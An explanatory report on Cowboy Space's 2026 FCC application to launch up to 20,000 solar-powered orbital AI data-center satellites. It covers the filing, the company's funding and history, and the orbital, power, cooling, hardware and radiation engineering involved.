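# Cowboy Space's application to the FCC for 20,000 orbital data centers

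## What Cowboy Space asked for, and who it is

In May 2026 Cowboy Space Corporation, a startup in San Carlos, California, asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for authority to launch and operate Stampede, a constellation of up to 20,000 satellites that would serve as data centers in low Earth orbit. The satellites would run artificial intelligence (AI) workloads on solar power. The FCC licenses commercial satellites' use of radio, so a private American constellation needs its approval even if radio is a minor part of the plan, as it is for Stampede. Cowboy Space wants to place the satellites in dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbits, 700 to 1,000 kilometers above the ground, and to begin launching them in 2028. Each would supply about one megawatt of electricity to a little under 800 AI chips.

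Cowboy Space had not received a license by early December 2026. In September, the FCC was still asking how large the satellites would be (SatNews, *The FCC Asked Cowboy Space How Big Its Satellites Are*, 2026). By late November, the agency had approved a much larger constellation from SpaceX, which *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) described as a first for the United States.

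Low Earth orbit extends up to about 2,000 kilometers above the ground. A satellite there moves across the sky, and regulators class its orbit as non-geostationary (NGSO), whereas a geostationary satellite stays over one point on the equator. A sun-synchronous orbit passes close to both poles, and its plane turns once a year as the Earth orbits the Sun, so the satellite passes over any given place at roughly the same local solar time. In a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit, the satellite follows the line between day and night and is almost always in sunlight.

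An orbital data center is a satellite, or a group of them, that mainly runs computers for customers. The computers in Stampede would use graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. On Earth, a new data center may wait years for a connection to the electricity grid. Cowboy Space told the FCC that it could avoid the wait by "putting the silicon next to the sunlight".

One megawatt is small by the standards of data centers on the ground. In slides for FCC officials in June 2026, Joseph Yaffe (2026), the company's chief operating officer and chief legal officer, used a 50-megawatt facility as the benchmark for a new data center. Matching it would take 50 Stampede satellites. The full constellation of 20,000 satellites, at one megawatt each, would total 20 gigawatts, as much as 400 such facilities. At the 792 GPUs per satellite given in the same slides, it would hold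 nearly 16 million GPUs.

Cowboy Space asked for permission to launch up to 20,000 satellites but has not promised to launch that many. According to SpaceNews' *Cowboy files plans for up to 20,000 orbital data centers*, Yaffe told the FCC that commercial service could begin with a single satellite and that the company would add others over the following months and years. It also asked the FCC to waive the usual deployment deadlines. Launching all 20,000 would more than double the number of working satellites in low Earth orbit, which Secure World Foundation's *SWF Filing* (2026) put at around 16,000 in July. The request is still the smallest of the four that SpaceNews compared. SpaceX applied for up to one million satellites, the startup Starcloud for 88,000, and Blue Origin for 51,600.

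### What the application contains

New Space Economy's *Cowboy Space FCC Application for Stampede Satellite Data Centers* (2026), the fullest public account of the paperwork, describes four documents: a legal narrative, a Technical Annex, a form called Schedule S, and an ownership exhibit.

In its legal narrative, Cowboy Space argues that power, land, cooling, grid connections and permits hold back AI computing on Earth. It ties Stampede to American leadership in AI, citing executive orders on data center permits and national AI policy. It also asks the FCC to waive several rules, saying the agency wrote them for constellations that use far more radio spectrum.

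The Technical Annex describes the orbits, the laser links that would carry nearly all the data, and the supplementary radio links. For radio, Cowboy Space requests 18.8 to 19.3 gigahertz for signals down to Earth and 28.6 to 29.1 gigahertz for signals up. It would use these bands for telemetry, tracking and command (TT&C), which lets operators monitor and control a satellite, and not for customers' data. The company would use them only when a satellite has just launched, is changing orbit, or is at the end of its life, or in an emergency when the lasers are unavailable.

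Cowboy Space listed only four representative satellites for Stampede on Schedule S, the FCC's standard form for a satellite system's orbits, antennas and frequencies. They are in four orbital planes, at altitudes between 830 and 860 kilometers, and have an expected working life of five years. Listing only four does not reduce the size of the company's request. Cowboy Space argues that neither the form nor the FCC's software can fully describe a system of this kind, so it asked for a waiver to describe the system in attached documents. New Space Economy notes that applicants with unconventional systems often rely on exhibits in this way.

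This arrangement makes the plan harder to judge. The altitudes on the form span 30 kilometers of a 300-kilometer band. For the rest, the FCC must rely on the annex, where the company calculated the strength of its radio signals at 700 and 1,000 kilometers but described much else in general terms. The Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit that works on the sustainable use of space, asked the agency to deny or defer this waiver and the others until the company supplies more technical detail.

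The largest gap in the application is the satellite design, which Cowboy Space told the FCC is unfinished. The company also said it will need to modify the license before service begins. If the FCC granted the application as it stands, it would approve the number of satellites, their orbits and their radio frequencies, and decide on the final hardware later.

Two other parts of the company's plans are outside the request. One is the rocket, whose upper stage (the last part to fire, and the part that reaches orbit) would stay in orbit and become the data center. The Federal Aviation Administration is the main regulator of launch vehicles, and the rocket was still being designed when the company applied. *Cowboy Space unveils 'Big Iron' rocket to launch 20,000 AI data centers* (Wall, 2026) gives late 2028 as the target for its debut. The other part is a separate constellation for beaming solar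 power to Earth. SpaceNews reported in May that Cowboy Space had not yet submitted plans for it to the FCC.

The satellite's design is still open, so the source of each figure matters. Yaffe's slides include one megawatt per satellite in a summary of the application, so the company has at least given the FCC that number as a feature of what it wants to license. The same summary describes the computing hardware as "hardware agnostic", which leaves the choice of chip open, although Cowboy Space's funding announcement named Nvidia's Space-1 Vera Rubin module. The mass is less certain. SatNews (2026) says the company told the FCC that each satellite would have a mass of 20 to 25 metric tons, but New Space Economy traces the figure to a TechCrunch report of 11 May. It is safer to read it as the company's expectation than as a term of the application. The FCC also asked about size in September,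 which it would have had little reason to do if the documents had already fixed it.

### Three dates for one filing

Sources give different dates for Cowboy Space's application. The file number is SAT-LOA-20260323-00135, where LOA stands for launch and operating authority and the next eight digits read as 23 March 2026. The FCC's *Applications Accepted for Filing* (2026), a public notice of 12 June, gives the filing date as 11 May. The trade press mostly used 14 May, the date in SpaceNews's report and in Advanced Television's *Cowboy Space wants 20,000 satellites for Stampede* (2026).

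The date in Cowboy Space's file number is seven weeks earlier than the filing, probably because the number records the day an applicant opened a file in the FCC's system, before submitting it. The same FCC notice has one other entry, a request by the satellite company Muon Space to change the altitude of a spacecraft. Its file number contains 19 May, but the FCC recorded the filing 16 days later, on 4 June.

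The gap between 11 and 14 May is harder to explain. The documents may have been dated 14 May, or reporters may not have been able to see them until then. 11 May is the better date to use because it comes from the regulator's own record. The company announced its new name and funding that same day, a Monday, according to Via Satellite's *Aetherflux Rebrands as Cowboy Space, Expanding Plans to In-Orbit Compute and Launch* (2026).

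In June the FCC accepted the application for filing, which meant only that it had found the application complete enough to consider after a first look. The agency reserved the right to send it back.

### From beaming power to selling computing

Baiju Bhatt, a co-founder and former co-chief executive of the stock-trading app Robinhood, founded Cowboy Space in 2024 as Aetherflux. The company originally planned to supply energy by using small satellites in low Earth orbit to collect sunlight and send it to receivers on the ground as an infrared laser beam. Reim (2025), in *Aetherflux Raises $50m, Eyes 2026 Laser Power Beaming Demo*, reported that the company saw the US Defense Department and disaster relief as potential users and planned to transmit about one kilowatt in a first test. The Defense Department provided money for a proof of concept through a fund for improving the armed forces'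 energy supply.

The company began turning to computing before it changed its name. In December 2025, as Aetherflux, it announced Galactic Brain, a project that aimed to have an orbital data center in commercial operation by the first quarter of 2027. The move makes some sense, because power beamed to Earth has to pass through the atmosphere to a receiver, and some is lost on the way. If the company uses the power to run chips in orbit, it only has to send down the results.

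By May 2026 the company planned to shift most of its work to computing and rockets, Bhatt said in Payload's *Aetherflux Rebrands, Pivots Business—and Raises $275M*, though it still meant to build a constellation to collect solar power. He said it was building a rocket to gain control over launch costs, and that the name Cowboy Space captured the scale of the new ambition. Energy remained part of the plan in the June slides, where Yaffe described the company as building an energy grid in space, with computing, power beaming and data transport as three uses of it.

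Cowboy Space raised $275 million at a valuation of $2 billion in a Series B, the second main round of venture funding. Index Ventures led the round. The new investors were IVP, Blossom Capital and SAIC, a technology contractor to the US government. Earlier investors Breakthrough Energy Ventures, Construct Capital, Andreessen Horowitz, NEA, Interlagos and Bhatt also took part. SatNews gives the valuation as post-money, meaning it includes the new cash. On that basis, the investors bought a little under 14% of the company.

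Sources differ on how much Cowboy Space has raised in total. In August 2026 SatNews put the disclosed equity at roughly $325 million, which matches the sum of the Series B and the $50 million Series A of April 2025. Yaffe's slides give a total of $365 million. Both figures can be right, because the SatNews figure covers only equity that the company had disclosed. Bhatt committed about $10 million of his own money at the start, which would explain a quarter of the $40 million difference. The rest is unlikely to have come from earlier outside investors, because Payload described the Series A as the company's first outside investment. The remaining possibilities are money raised without an announcement after April 2025 and government funding counted as money raised, but the slides have no breakdown that would show which is correct.

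SpaceNews reported, citing the application, that Bhatt and his affiliates hold about 65% of the voting stock. That is enough to win any shareholder vote that needs a simple majority. Founders' shares often carry more votes than investors' shares, so the figure doesn't show how much of the $2 billion belongs to him.

When it applied, Cowboy Space was very small for a company proposing to build satellites, a rocket and its own solar cells. Yaffe put the staff at about 45 in June 2026, including people from SpaceX, Blue Origin and NASA, with a laboratory and clean room in San Carlos and an office planned in Seattle. Yaffe had joined in January from the law firm Skadden, where he ran the Palo Alto office.

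The company had also never flown anything. The Secure World Foundation pointed out in its comments to the FCC that Cowboy Space had not operated a constellation of any size and that its first demonstration was still three months away. The company launched that mission, a satellite named Reason-1, in October 2026. The satellite is meant to send power to a receiver on the ground with a kilowatt-class laser, which tests the optics and the power system but not the data center business the company wants a license for. Cowboy Space plans to fly its first GPUs in the first half of 2027, in a demonstration that will switch them on and off repeatedly and measure how radiation affects them. Under the Galactic Brain plan, paying customers would have been using an orbital data center by then. The one-megawatt satellites are now due to start launching at the end of 2028.

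## The orbit and the solar power it provides

Cowboy Space's case for computing in orbit depends on near-constant sunlight. In the June slides, Yaffe promised "near-continuous solar illumination", which is accurate for the orbits the company has requested. Via Satellite's *Cowboy Space Files for 20,000-Satellite Constellation for Data Center Services* (2026) quotes the application as calling the energy "continuous", which is not quite right, because each Stampede satellite would pass through Earth's shadow on every orbit for 8 to 12 weeks of every year.

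### How the orbit stays lined up with the Sun

If Earth were perfectly round, a satellite's orbital plane would keep facing the same way in space as Earth traveled around the Sun. A satellite that started out orbiting above the line between day and night would, three months later, pass over places where it was noon and midnight and spend more than a third of each orbit in Earth's shadow. For the satellite to stay above that line, its orbital plane has to turn 360 degrees a year, or 0.9856 degrees a day, in the same direction as Earth moves around the Sun.

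Earth's shape supplies that turn without using any fuel. The planet bulges at the equator, where its radius is about 21 kilometers greater than at the poles, and the extra mass pulls a satellite in a tilted orbit slightly toward the equator. The orbit responds as a spinning top does to gravity: it swings around sideways instead of falling over. The plane keeps its tilt and slowly rotates about Earth's axis. For a circular orbit, the rate is

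dΩ/dt = −(3/2) × J₂ × (R/a)² × n × cos i

Here Ω is the direction the plane faces, J₂ (0.001083) measures the size of the bulge, R is Earth's equatorial radius (6,378 kilometers), and a is the distance from Earth's center to the satellite. n is the speed at which the satellite circles Earth, in degrees per day, and i is the inclination, the angle between the orbit and the equator.

Because of the minus sign, the orbital plane turns west when a satellite travels eastward, with an inclination below 90 degrees. A sun-synchronous plane has to turn east, so its inclination must be a little more than 90 degrees, and the satellite flies slightly against Earth's rotation.

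At 700 kilometers, a satellite circles the Earth every 98.8 minutes, and everything in the formula except cos i comes to 6.92 degrees a day. Dividing 0.9856 by 6.92 gives a cosine of −0.142, which corresponds to an inclination of 98.2 degrees. At 1,000 kilometers, the satellite moves more slowly and the Earth's bulge affects its orbit less, so the figure falls to 5.98 degrees a day and the required inclination rises to 99.5 degrees. NASA's *RSDO Rapid IV Catalog* (2024), a list of ready-made spacecraft designs, gives 98 degrees for sun-synchronous orbits at 700 and 705 kilometers, which agrees with the calculation.

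At 700 kilometers, an inclination error of a tenth of a degree would make the orbital plane drift away from the day-night line by more than 4 degrees a year, or over 20 degrees in the five-year working life given on Schedule S. Each satellite will therefore need some propellant to correct its orbit, as well as to avoid collisions.

### Why the satellites still enter Earth's shadow

A satellite would stay in sunlight all year if its orbital plane always faced the Sun directly. It can't because Earth's axis is tilted 23.4 degrees and a sun-synchronous orbit is tilted 8 to 10 degrees away from the poles. At one solstice the two tilts partly cancel, and the satellite stays in sunlight. At the other they add up, leaving the plane 31.6 degrees away from directly facing the Sun at an altitude of 700 kilometers and 32.9 degrees at 1,000 kilometers.

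Engineers describe this with the beta angle, β, between the direction of the Sun and the orbital plane. It would be 90 degrees if the plane faced the Sun squarely, so its lowest values here are 58.4 degrees at 700 kilometers and 57.1 degrees at 1,000. A satellite avoids the shadow only if β is larger than the angle whose sine is R/a, which is 64.3 degrees at the lower altitude and 59.8 degrees at the higher one. Both orbits fail the test. Treating the shadow as a cylinder as wide as the Earth, the share of an orbit spent in darkness is

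share in shadow = arccos( √(1 − (R/a)²) / cos β ) / 180°

At 700 kilometers, the longest eclipse lasts 19% of the orbit, or nearly 19 minutes. At 1,000 kilometers, it lasts a little over 12%, or 13 minutes. The four sample satellites on Schedule S, at 830 to 860 kilometers, would have eclipses of up to about 16 minutes.

| | 700 km | 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one orbit | 98.8 minutes | 105.1 minutes |
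| Inclination | 98.2° | 99.5° |
| Longest eclipse | 18.8 minutes | 13.0 minutes |
| Length of the eclipse season | about 12 weeks | about 8 weeks |
| Share of the whole year in shadow | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| Energy to run one megawatt through the longest eclipse | 0.31 MWh | 0.22 MWh |

Over a full year, then, a Stampede satellite would be in sunlight for about 97 to 98.5% of the time.

The eclipse season depends on which way the satellite travels. Satellites that cross the equator northbound at dusk have eclipses around the June solstice, over the Antarctic, and those that cross northbound at dawn have them around the December solstice, over the Arctic. Cowboy Space could divide the fleet between the two, so that no more than half the satellites had eclipses in any one season. However, the two groups would meet almost head-on where their orbits crossed, so they would have to fly at different altitudes.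 December is the slightly better season for eclipses, because sunlight is about 7% stronger in early January, when Earth is closest to the Sun, than in early July.

### Why 700 to 1,000 kilometers

According to New Space Economy, Cowboy Space told the FCC that it chose its orbits to get as much solar power as possible and to reduce overlap with other large constellations proposed for sun-synchronous orbits. These orbits are above many of the satellites that provide broadband from low Earth orbit.

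The need for sunlight explains the choice of a dawn-dusk orbit well, but it only weakly explains the altitude. At 550 kilometers, a dawn-dusk satellite would have eclipses of up to about 22 minutes, three minutes longer than at 700 kilometers. Going from 700 to 1,000 kilometers adds about 2% to the year's sunlight. Eclipses disappear only at around 1,400 kilometers, well above the proposed band. Higher orbits also expose the chips to more radiation, and dead satellites stay in them longer, so a 2% gain in energy would hardly justify the extra altitude by itself.

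Avoiding other constellations is probably the stronger reason, though it works only partly because SpaceX asked for orbits between 500 and 2,000 kilometers, some of them sun-synchronous. A wide band at least gives Cowboy Space room to stack its satellites in layers, since they all need to be near the same day-night line and cannot spread around the globe as a broadband constellation does. A rocket can also reach that line directly only around dawn and dusk, when Earth's rotation carries the launch site beneath it.

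### Batteries or slower chips

To keep one megawatt of computing running through a 19-minute eclipse, a satellite at 700 kilometers would have to store 0.31 megawatt-hours. Its battery would need more capacity than that, because fully draining lithium-ion cells wears them out quickly, and the battery would go through about 1,200 cycles a year, or 6,000 in five years. If the satellite used 60% of the capacity each time, it would need about 0.5 megawatt-hours. At 150 watt-hours per kilogram, a reasonable figure for a complete battery pack, the battery would have a mass of 3.5 metric tons. The company expects the whole satellite to have a mass of 20 to 25 tons.

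The battery also has to recharge before the next eclipse. In the worst weeks at 700 kilometers, the satellite has 80 minutes of sunlight to do this while running the chips. Allowing for a 10% loss in the battery, the solar array would have to produce about 1.26 megawatts, a quarter more than the chips use. The extra capacity would be unnecessary for most of the year.

The alternative is to slow or stop the chips while the satellite is in Earth's shadow. Even if they stopped completely, a satellite at 700 kilometers would lose only 3.4% of its computing over the year. It would still need a battery for its controls, pumps and communications, but a far smaller one. For work that can wait, that loss seems worthwhile to save several tons and a quarter of the solar array. The approach suits other work badly, because the interruptions would come about 15 times a day for 12 weeks, and a job spread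 across many satellites might have to stop whenever one of them entered the shadow.

Cowboy Space has not said publicly whether customers would have the one megawatt through an eclipse. New Space Economy reports that the company commits in its Technical Annex to fitting all batteries with failsafes, so the satellites will carry some, but Yaffe's slides don't give their capacity.

### How large the solar array has to be

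Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers an average of about 1,361 watts per square meter. The best cells in regular use on satellites, which stack several semiconductors to capture different colors of light, turn about 30% of that into electricity, or 408 watts. Generating one megawatt would therefore take about 2,450 square meters of cells before losses. Heat, gaps between cells, wiring, power conversion and radiation damage all reduce the output, and if they reduce it by 30% in total, the satellite needs about 3,500 square meters. Silicon cells are much cheaper but only 22% efficient, so they would need about 3,300 square meters before losses and 4,800 with the same 30% loss.

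These figures assume that the array faces the Sun directly. One attraction of a dawn-dusk orbit is that an array fixed flat in the orbital plane would face the Sun almost directly for part of the year. At the eclipse solstice, however, it would lose about 15% of its power unless the satellite tilted to compensate. The figures also leave out the power for pumps, lasers and control systems, and the extra array that a full-size battery would need.

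The largest solar array in orbit belongs to the International Space Station. Its eight original wings, each about 35 meters long and 12 meters wide, cover around 2,500 square meters, close to the low end of the range for one Stampede satellite. They supply only about 100 kilowatts of usable power because their silicon cells are old and inefficient and the station spends up to 36 minutes of each orbit in shadow. NASA's newer roll-out arrays on the station are a better guide, since each produces more than 20 kilowatts from about 110 square meters. At 20 kilowatts each, one megawatt would take 50 of them, or 5,500 square meters, so the calculated range may be too low for real hardware.

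Astronauts and robotic arms installed the station's original solar wings over four shuttle flights between 2000 and 2009. Cowboy Space wants to unfold at least as much area from each of thousands of upper stages, with nobody there to free a stuck panel.

Yaffe's June slides show "60 meter deployable solar wings" but don't give their width. *Cowboy Space Reveals Big Iron Data Center Rocket* (Woodburn, 2026) reports that in October the company gave the size of the whole satellite as 132 meters by 73 meters. The FCC had asked for the dimensions in a letter dated 28 August, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Cowboy Space's Big Iron Turns a Rocket's Upper Stage* (2026).

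Two 60-meter wings with 12 meters between them for the body account for the 132-meter length. The 73-meter width is harder to explain, because two wings of that length would need to be only 25 meters wide to provide 3,000 square meters. If they filled the full 73 meters, they would cover 8,760 square meters, and one megawatt would be about 8% of the sunlight falling on them.

The 73 meters may be the widest point of an irregular shape, or may include something other than solar cells. The company may also be planning to use cheap, inefficient cells over a very large area, or to leave a wide margin for damage and aging. In any of these cases, an array big enough for one megawatt would fit within the stated dimensions. Deploying it is harder. Woodburn reports that the nitrogen used to pressurize the upper stage would also open the wings. This method saves mass, but the company has not yet demonstrated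 it in orbit at anything like this size.

### Making the cells in-house

Cowboy Space plans to make its own solar cells. Yaffe told the FCC in June that the company had bought machinery for "in-house 10MW+ PV [photovoltaic] manufacturing". It was still narrowing down its choice of cell, running simulations of materials, and designing the equipment to deploy the arrays. It had also signed a cooperative research agreement on next-generation manufacturing with the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies.

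The choice of cell affects the cost, supply and lifespan of the solar wings as well as their size. Multi-layer cells are efficient and resist radiation well, but manufacturers make them in small volumes and at a very high price per watt. Silicon is cheap and plentiful, but it needs more area and generally loses output faster under radiation. Perovskites, a newer family of materials that manufacturers can deposit in thin films, could be both light and cheap, but they have little record of lasting for years in orbit. The agreement on next-generation manufacturing suggests that the company is considering alternatives to the usual space cells, but it doesn't show which type the company will pick.

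If the 10 megawatts is a yearly output, which is unclear from the slides, it would equip somewhat fewer than 10 satellites a year after losses, enough for the first few launches. A fleet of 20,000 satellites with a five-year life would need 4,000 replacements a year. Those would require more than 4 gigawatts of new cells, at least 400 times as much. At 3,000 square meters per satellite, the full fleet's arrays would cover 60 square kilometers, about the land area of Manhattan.

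*Cowboy Space leases a huge facility in the Seattle area* (Boyle, 2026) reports that the company has leased a plant in Kent, Washington, where it will build its data center spacecraft. The plant covers 291,035 square feet, or about 27,000 square meters, which is the area of nine arrays of 3,000 square meters each.

SpaceX is also buying a complete production line for heterojunction solar cells, a high-efficiency type of silicon cell. The German manufacturer Singulus agreed in November 2026 to supply the line and expects to deliver more, according to Evertiq's *Singulus to supply HJT solar cell line to SpaceX* (2026). The cells could go into satellites or into panels on the ground. If SpaceX means them for orbit, it has chosen silicon's low cost over the higher efficiency of multi-layer cells.

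### How much more sunlight a panel gets in orbit

A square meter of solar panel facing the Sun in a Stampede orbit would receive about 11,500 kilowatt-hours of sunlight a year. That is nearly five times the roughly 2,400 that a fixed panel of the same size receives in the deserts of the American Southwest, and ten times the 1,150 or so that one receives in northern Germany. It is about four times what a desert panel receives if it turns to follow the Sun.

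The difference in storage is greater. To run one megawatt on solar power alone, a desert data center would need about 14 megawatt-hours of batteries for a 14-hour winter night, and more for cloudy days. In orbit at 700 kilometers, the same load would need 0.31 megawatt-hours for the longest eclipse. Few data centers on the ground try to run on solar power alone, since they can draw on the grid or burn gas at night.

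## Cooling the chips and keeping them working

Nearly all the electricity a Stampede satellite used would turn into heat. A GPU does no mechanical work, so a chip drawing one kilowatt gives off one kilowatt of heat. Only a little energy would leave the satellite as laser light and radio signals. To run its chips continuously, each satellite would have to radiate about one megawatt of heat as infrared light.

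Chips are hard to cool in space, even though space is cold, because a vacuum contains almost nothing to carry heat away. On Earth, air or water does this. A bare GPU module that drew one kilowatt and had a tenth of a square meter of surface would have to reach about 390°C before it radiated heat as fast as it produced it. The chip would fail well below that temperature, so the satellite has to spread the heat over a much larger area. Data Center Frontier's *Cowboy Space and the Case for Orbital AI Data Centers* calls cooling at the megawatt scale "one of the primary architectural constraints".

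### From chip to radiator

Heat from the chip would pass into a cold plate, a metal block with channels for liquid. A pump would push coolant through the channels and out to the radiators, large panels with a coating that emits infrared well and reflects most sunlight. Heat flows only from hot to cold, so the temperature drops a few degrees at each step and the radiator always runs cooler than the chip.

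Woodburn reports that Cowboy Space would cool the chips with ammonia drawn from the satellite's propellant. The International Space Station already uses ammonia in its external cooling loops. Ammonia absorbs a lot of heat when it boils, so a flow of one kilogram a second, boiling at the chips and condensing in the radiators, would carry about a megawatt. If the ammonia stayed liquid and warmed by only 10 degrees, carrying the same heat would take about 20 kilograms a second. The drawback is that the pressure needed to keep ammonia liquid rises with temperature, reaching about 24 times atmospheric pressure at 57°C, so hotter radiators need stronger plumbing.

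Ammonia also fits a commitment in the application, because any that leaked would evaporate quickly. According to New Space Economy, Cowboy Space told the FCC that its satellites would contain no liquids that persist as droplets. In the 1980s, Soviet nuclear-powered satellites left droplets of liquid-metal coolant at around 900 kilometers, within the band that Stampede would use, and some of the droplets are still in orbit.

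### How large the radiators would have to be

The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the heat that a surface radiates:

P = ε × σ × A × T⁴

P is the heat in watts, A is the radiating area in square meters, and T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The emissivity, ε, is the heat the surface radiates as a fraction of what a perfect emitter would radiate, and good radiator coatings reach about 0.9.

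At 300 K, or 27°C, each square meter of such a surface emits 413 watts. A flat panel emits from both faces, so radiating one megawatt takes about 1,210 square meters of panel at that temperature and about 830 at 330 K, or 57°C. Emission rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a radiator that is 10% hotter on the kelvin scale needs nearly a third less area.

The chips limit how far Cowboy Space can use this. The hardware it names is NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system, whose ground version is designed to accept cooling water at up to 45°C (318 K). At that temperature, the panels would cover about 960 square meters.

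The radiators also absorb heat from outside. A white panel facing the Sun would absorb about 270 watts per square meter, and more as its coating aged. A dawn-dusk orbit makes this easy to avoid, because the Sun stays on one side of the satellite and the radiators can be kept edge-on to it, at right angles to the solar wings. Earth's infrared is harder to avoid. Even a panel edge-on to both the Sun and the ground would absorb about 100 watts per square meter at an altitude of 700 kilometers, counting both faces. The backs of the solar wings, at around 30°C, would add some heat that the table leaves out.

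| Radiator temperature | Panel area for one megawatt | Area with Earth's heat included | Heat that the skin of a 25-meter stage could shed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27°C) | 1,210 m² | 1,380 m² | 120 kW |
| 318 K (45°C) | 960 m² | 1,060 m² | 150 kW |
| 330 K (57°C) | 830 m² | 900 m² | 180 kW |

The space station's main cooling loops can remove about 70 kilowatts, a fourteenth of the heat from one Stampede satellite. Their radiators have a mass of roughly 14 kilograms per square meter. At that density, a Stampede satellite's radiators would weigh 13 to 19 tons, and the company expects the whole satellite to weigh 20 to 25 tons. Cowboy Space will need radiators several times lighter per square meter than the station's.

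### The rocket's skin as a radiator

Cowboy Space plans to cool the chips using metal that it has to launch anyway. Bhatt spoke of "using the stage structure itself as a radiator" in SpaceNews' *Cowboy raises $275 million to build rockets with orbital data center upper*. In October, Yaffe told Woodburn that a company building a separate satellite for its GPUs has to add radiators, and so pays to lift the same metal twice.

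The upper stage's skin is too small to radiate all the heat. The company says its rocket will be 86 meters tall and narrow enough to travel by road. SpaceX's Falcon 9, which also travels by road, is 3.7 meters wide. An upper stage of that width and 25 meters long would have about 290 square meters of skin around its sides, and only the outer face can radiate to space. It would shed 120 to 180 kilowatts, or 12 to 18% of the heat. A stage 5 meters wide and 30 meters long would shed 195 to 285 kilowatts. Even the skin of an entire 86-meter rocket, at Falcon 9's width, would shed well under a megawatt.

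Those figures are also generous, since they ignore sunlight on the stage and assume a good coating. The rocket's bare stainless steel radiates heat poorly, so the company would have to apply a coating that survives the ascent. If the upper stage burns liquid oxygen, as the first stage will, some of its skin is also the wall of a tank at about −180°C during launch. Ammonia freezes at −78°C, so the company would have to keep the coolant pipes on that wall empty until the tank had drained. The joints would also have to survive a temperature change of more than 200°C.

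A hotter skin would shed more heat, but the skin of the smaller of the two stages would have to reach about 235°C to shed a megawatt, and chips cannot run that hot. A heat pump could keep the skin hotter than the chips, but even a perfect one would use about 0.6 watts of power for every watt of heat it moved, and the skin would have to shed that energy too.

The satellite therefore needs separate radiators, and Yaffe's June slides list them next to the solar wings. Bhatt's statement makes sense if the skin radiates some of the heat. On the 25-meter stage, the skin would replace about 145 square meters of two-sided panel. That would save two tons if the panels weighed as much per square meter as the space station's, and less if they were lighter. Roughly 750 to 1,200 square meters would still have to unfold in orbit. Radiators may also explain part of the satellite's 73-meter width, which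 solar wings alone don't easily explain. Two 30-meter panels, one on each side of a 13-meter body, would add up to that width.

### What computer the satellite would carry

The June slides list 792 GPUs per satellite. Dividing one megawatt among them leaves 1.26 kilowatts each, which must cover the GPU and its share of the processors, memory, networking, pumps and losses in power conversion. In October, the company described the payload as five racks of NVIDIA Vera Rubin GPUs, which Nexithon Technologies puts at about one megawatt in total. The standard NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs, so five would hold 360, with about 2.8 kilowatts per GPU.

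The two counts may describe similar hardware. Each Rubin GPU contains two large pieces of silicon, and NVIDIA at one time counted each piece as a GPU. Counted that way, five racks hold 720 GPUs, and 792 would be five and a half racks. Cowboy Space may instead have first planned around chips that use less power. NVIDIA's older DGX H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts for eight GPUs, or 1.28 kilowatts each, which is close to the figure from the slides. At 360 GPUs per satellite, 20,000 satellites would hold 7.2 million GPUs, compared with nearly 16 million at 792 per satellite.

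The FCC application leaves the choice of chip open, so it would not settle the question. SpaceNews reports that Cowboy Space plans to use NVIDIA's Space-1 Vera Rubin module for its first computing test in orbit. NVIDIA (2026) announced the module in March and named Cowboy Space, then called Aetherflux, as one of six users of its space platforms.

Those six companies may not have been using Space-1. Payload's *Nvidia Announces New Hardware to Unlock Orbital Data Centers* reported that Space-1 was not yet commercially available, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Vera Rubin Space Module* (2026) found no release date. NVIDIA's product page, *Space Computing*, calls two smaller products, Jetson Orin and IGX Thor, the leading hardware for computing in orbit today.

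NVIDIA says Space-1 will deliver up to 25 times the AI computing of an H100, the GPU it launched in 2022. That figure probably compares speeds at different levels of numerical precision. SiliconANGLE (2026) gives a Rubin GPU's speed as 50 petaflops, or 50 million billion operations a second, with four-bit numbers. An H100 reaches about two petaflops with eight-bit numbers. The Rubin figure is 25 times as high, but part of the gain comes from the lower precision, which suits some AI models better than others. SiliconANGLE also noted that NVIDIA had not said how many processors the module contains, though an image at the launch appeared to show two.

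A module with two processors has far less computing power than five racks. NVIDIA (2026) came closer to what Cowboy Space needs on 1 December, when it announced Kyber Galaxy, a version of the whole NVL72 system for orbital data centers. It has 72 GPUs and 36 central processors, and SpaceX is due to launch it in 2027, according to *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth* (Udinmwen, 2026). *Nvidia Would Rather Blast Its GPUs Into Space Than Sell Them to* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that it takes up a third of the space of the ground version and sheds heat through liquid loops and deployable radiators.

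Five of these systems would match the five racks in Cowboy Space's October design. However, NVIDIA is developing Kyber Galaxy with SpaceX, whose planned Starmind satellites would each have about 250 kilowatts, enough for one system. If SpaceX and Cowboy Space keep to their schedules, SpaceX will fly rack-scale hardware at least a year before the first Stampede satellite. That would give Cowboy Space useful evidence that the chips work, but it would also give SpaceX a head start.

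### What radiation does to chips

Earth's atmosphere and magnetic field protect computers on the ground from most charged particles. In orbit, a proton or heavier ion can pass through a chip, knocking electrons loose along its path. If enough of that charge collects in a memory cell, a stored 0 becomes a 1, or the reverse, which engineers call a bit flip. Server GPUs already store extra bits that let them correct most single errors in memory. An error in the arithmetic circuits is more dangerous, because the chip may return a wrong answer without warning.

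A particle can also cause latch-up by switching on an unintended path between the power supply and ground. Current then flows until something cuts the power, and can burn out the circuit. The core of a modern GPU runs at less than one volt, usually too little to sustain latch-up, but the circuits around it run at higher voltages. Satellite computers commonly guard against latch-up by monitoring for a jump in current. Such a jump is harder to detect in a GPU, whose current can exceed 1,000 amps in normal use and change by hundreds of amps with its workload.

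Other damage builds up slowly. Radiation leaves trapped charge in a chip's insulating layers, which makes transistors leak current and switch at the wrong voltage. It also knocks atoms out of place in the silicon. Engineers measure the accumulated dose in rads, where one rad is a hundredth of a joule absorbed per kilogram.

The radiation dose depends heavily on altitude. Most of the dose that gets through shielding comes from protons that Earth's magnetic field traps in the inner Van Allen belt. The belt comes closest to the ground over the South Atlantic and Brazil, and a satellite in a near-polar orbit crosses that region several times a day. A satellite at 1,000 kilometers flies deeper into the belt on each crossing than one at 700 kilometers, and its exposure to energetic protons is several times higher.

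Earth's magnetic field gives less protection against cosmic rays and solar storms near the poles. Satellites launched in late 2028 would spend much of their lives around the next solar minimum, expected in about 2030 or 2031. They should face fewer solar storms than satellites flying today, but somewhat more cosmic rays and trapped protons, which both increase when the Sun is quiet.

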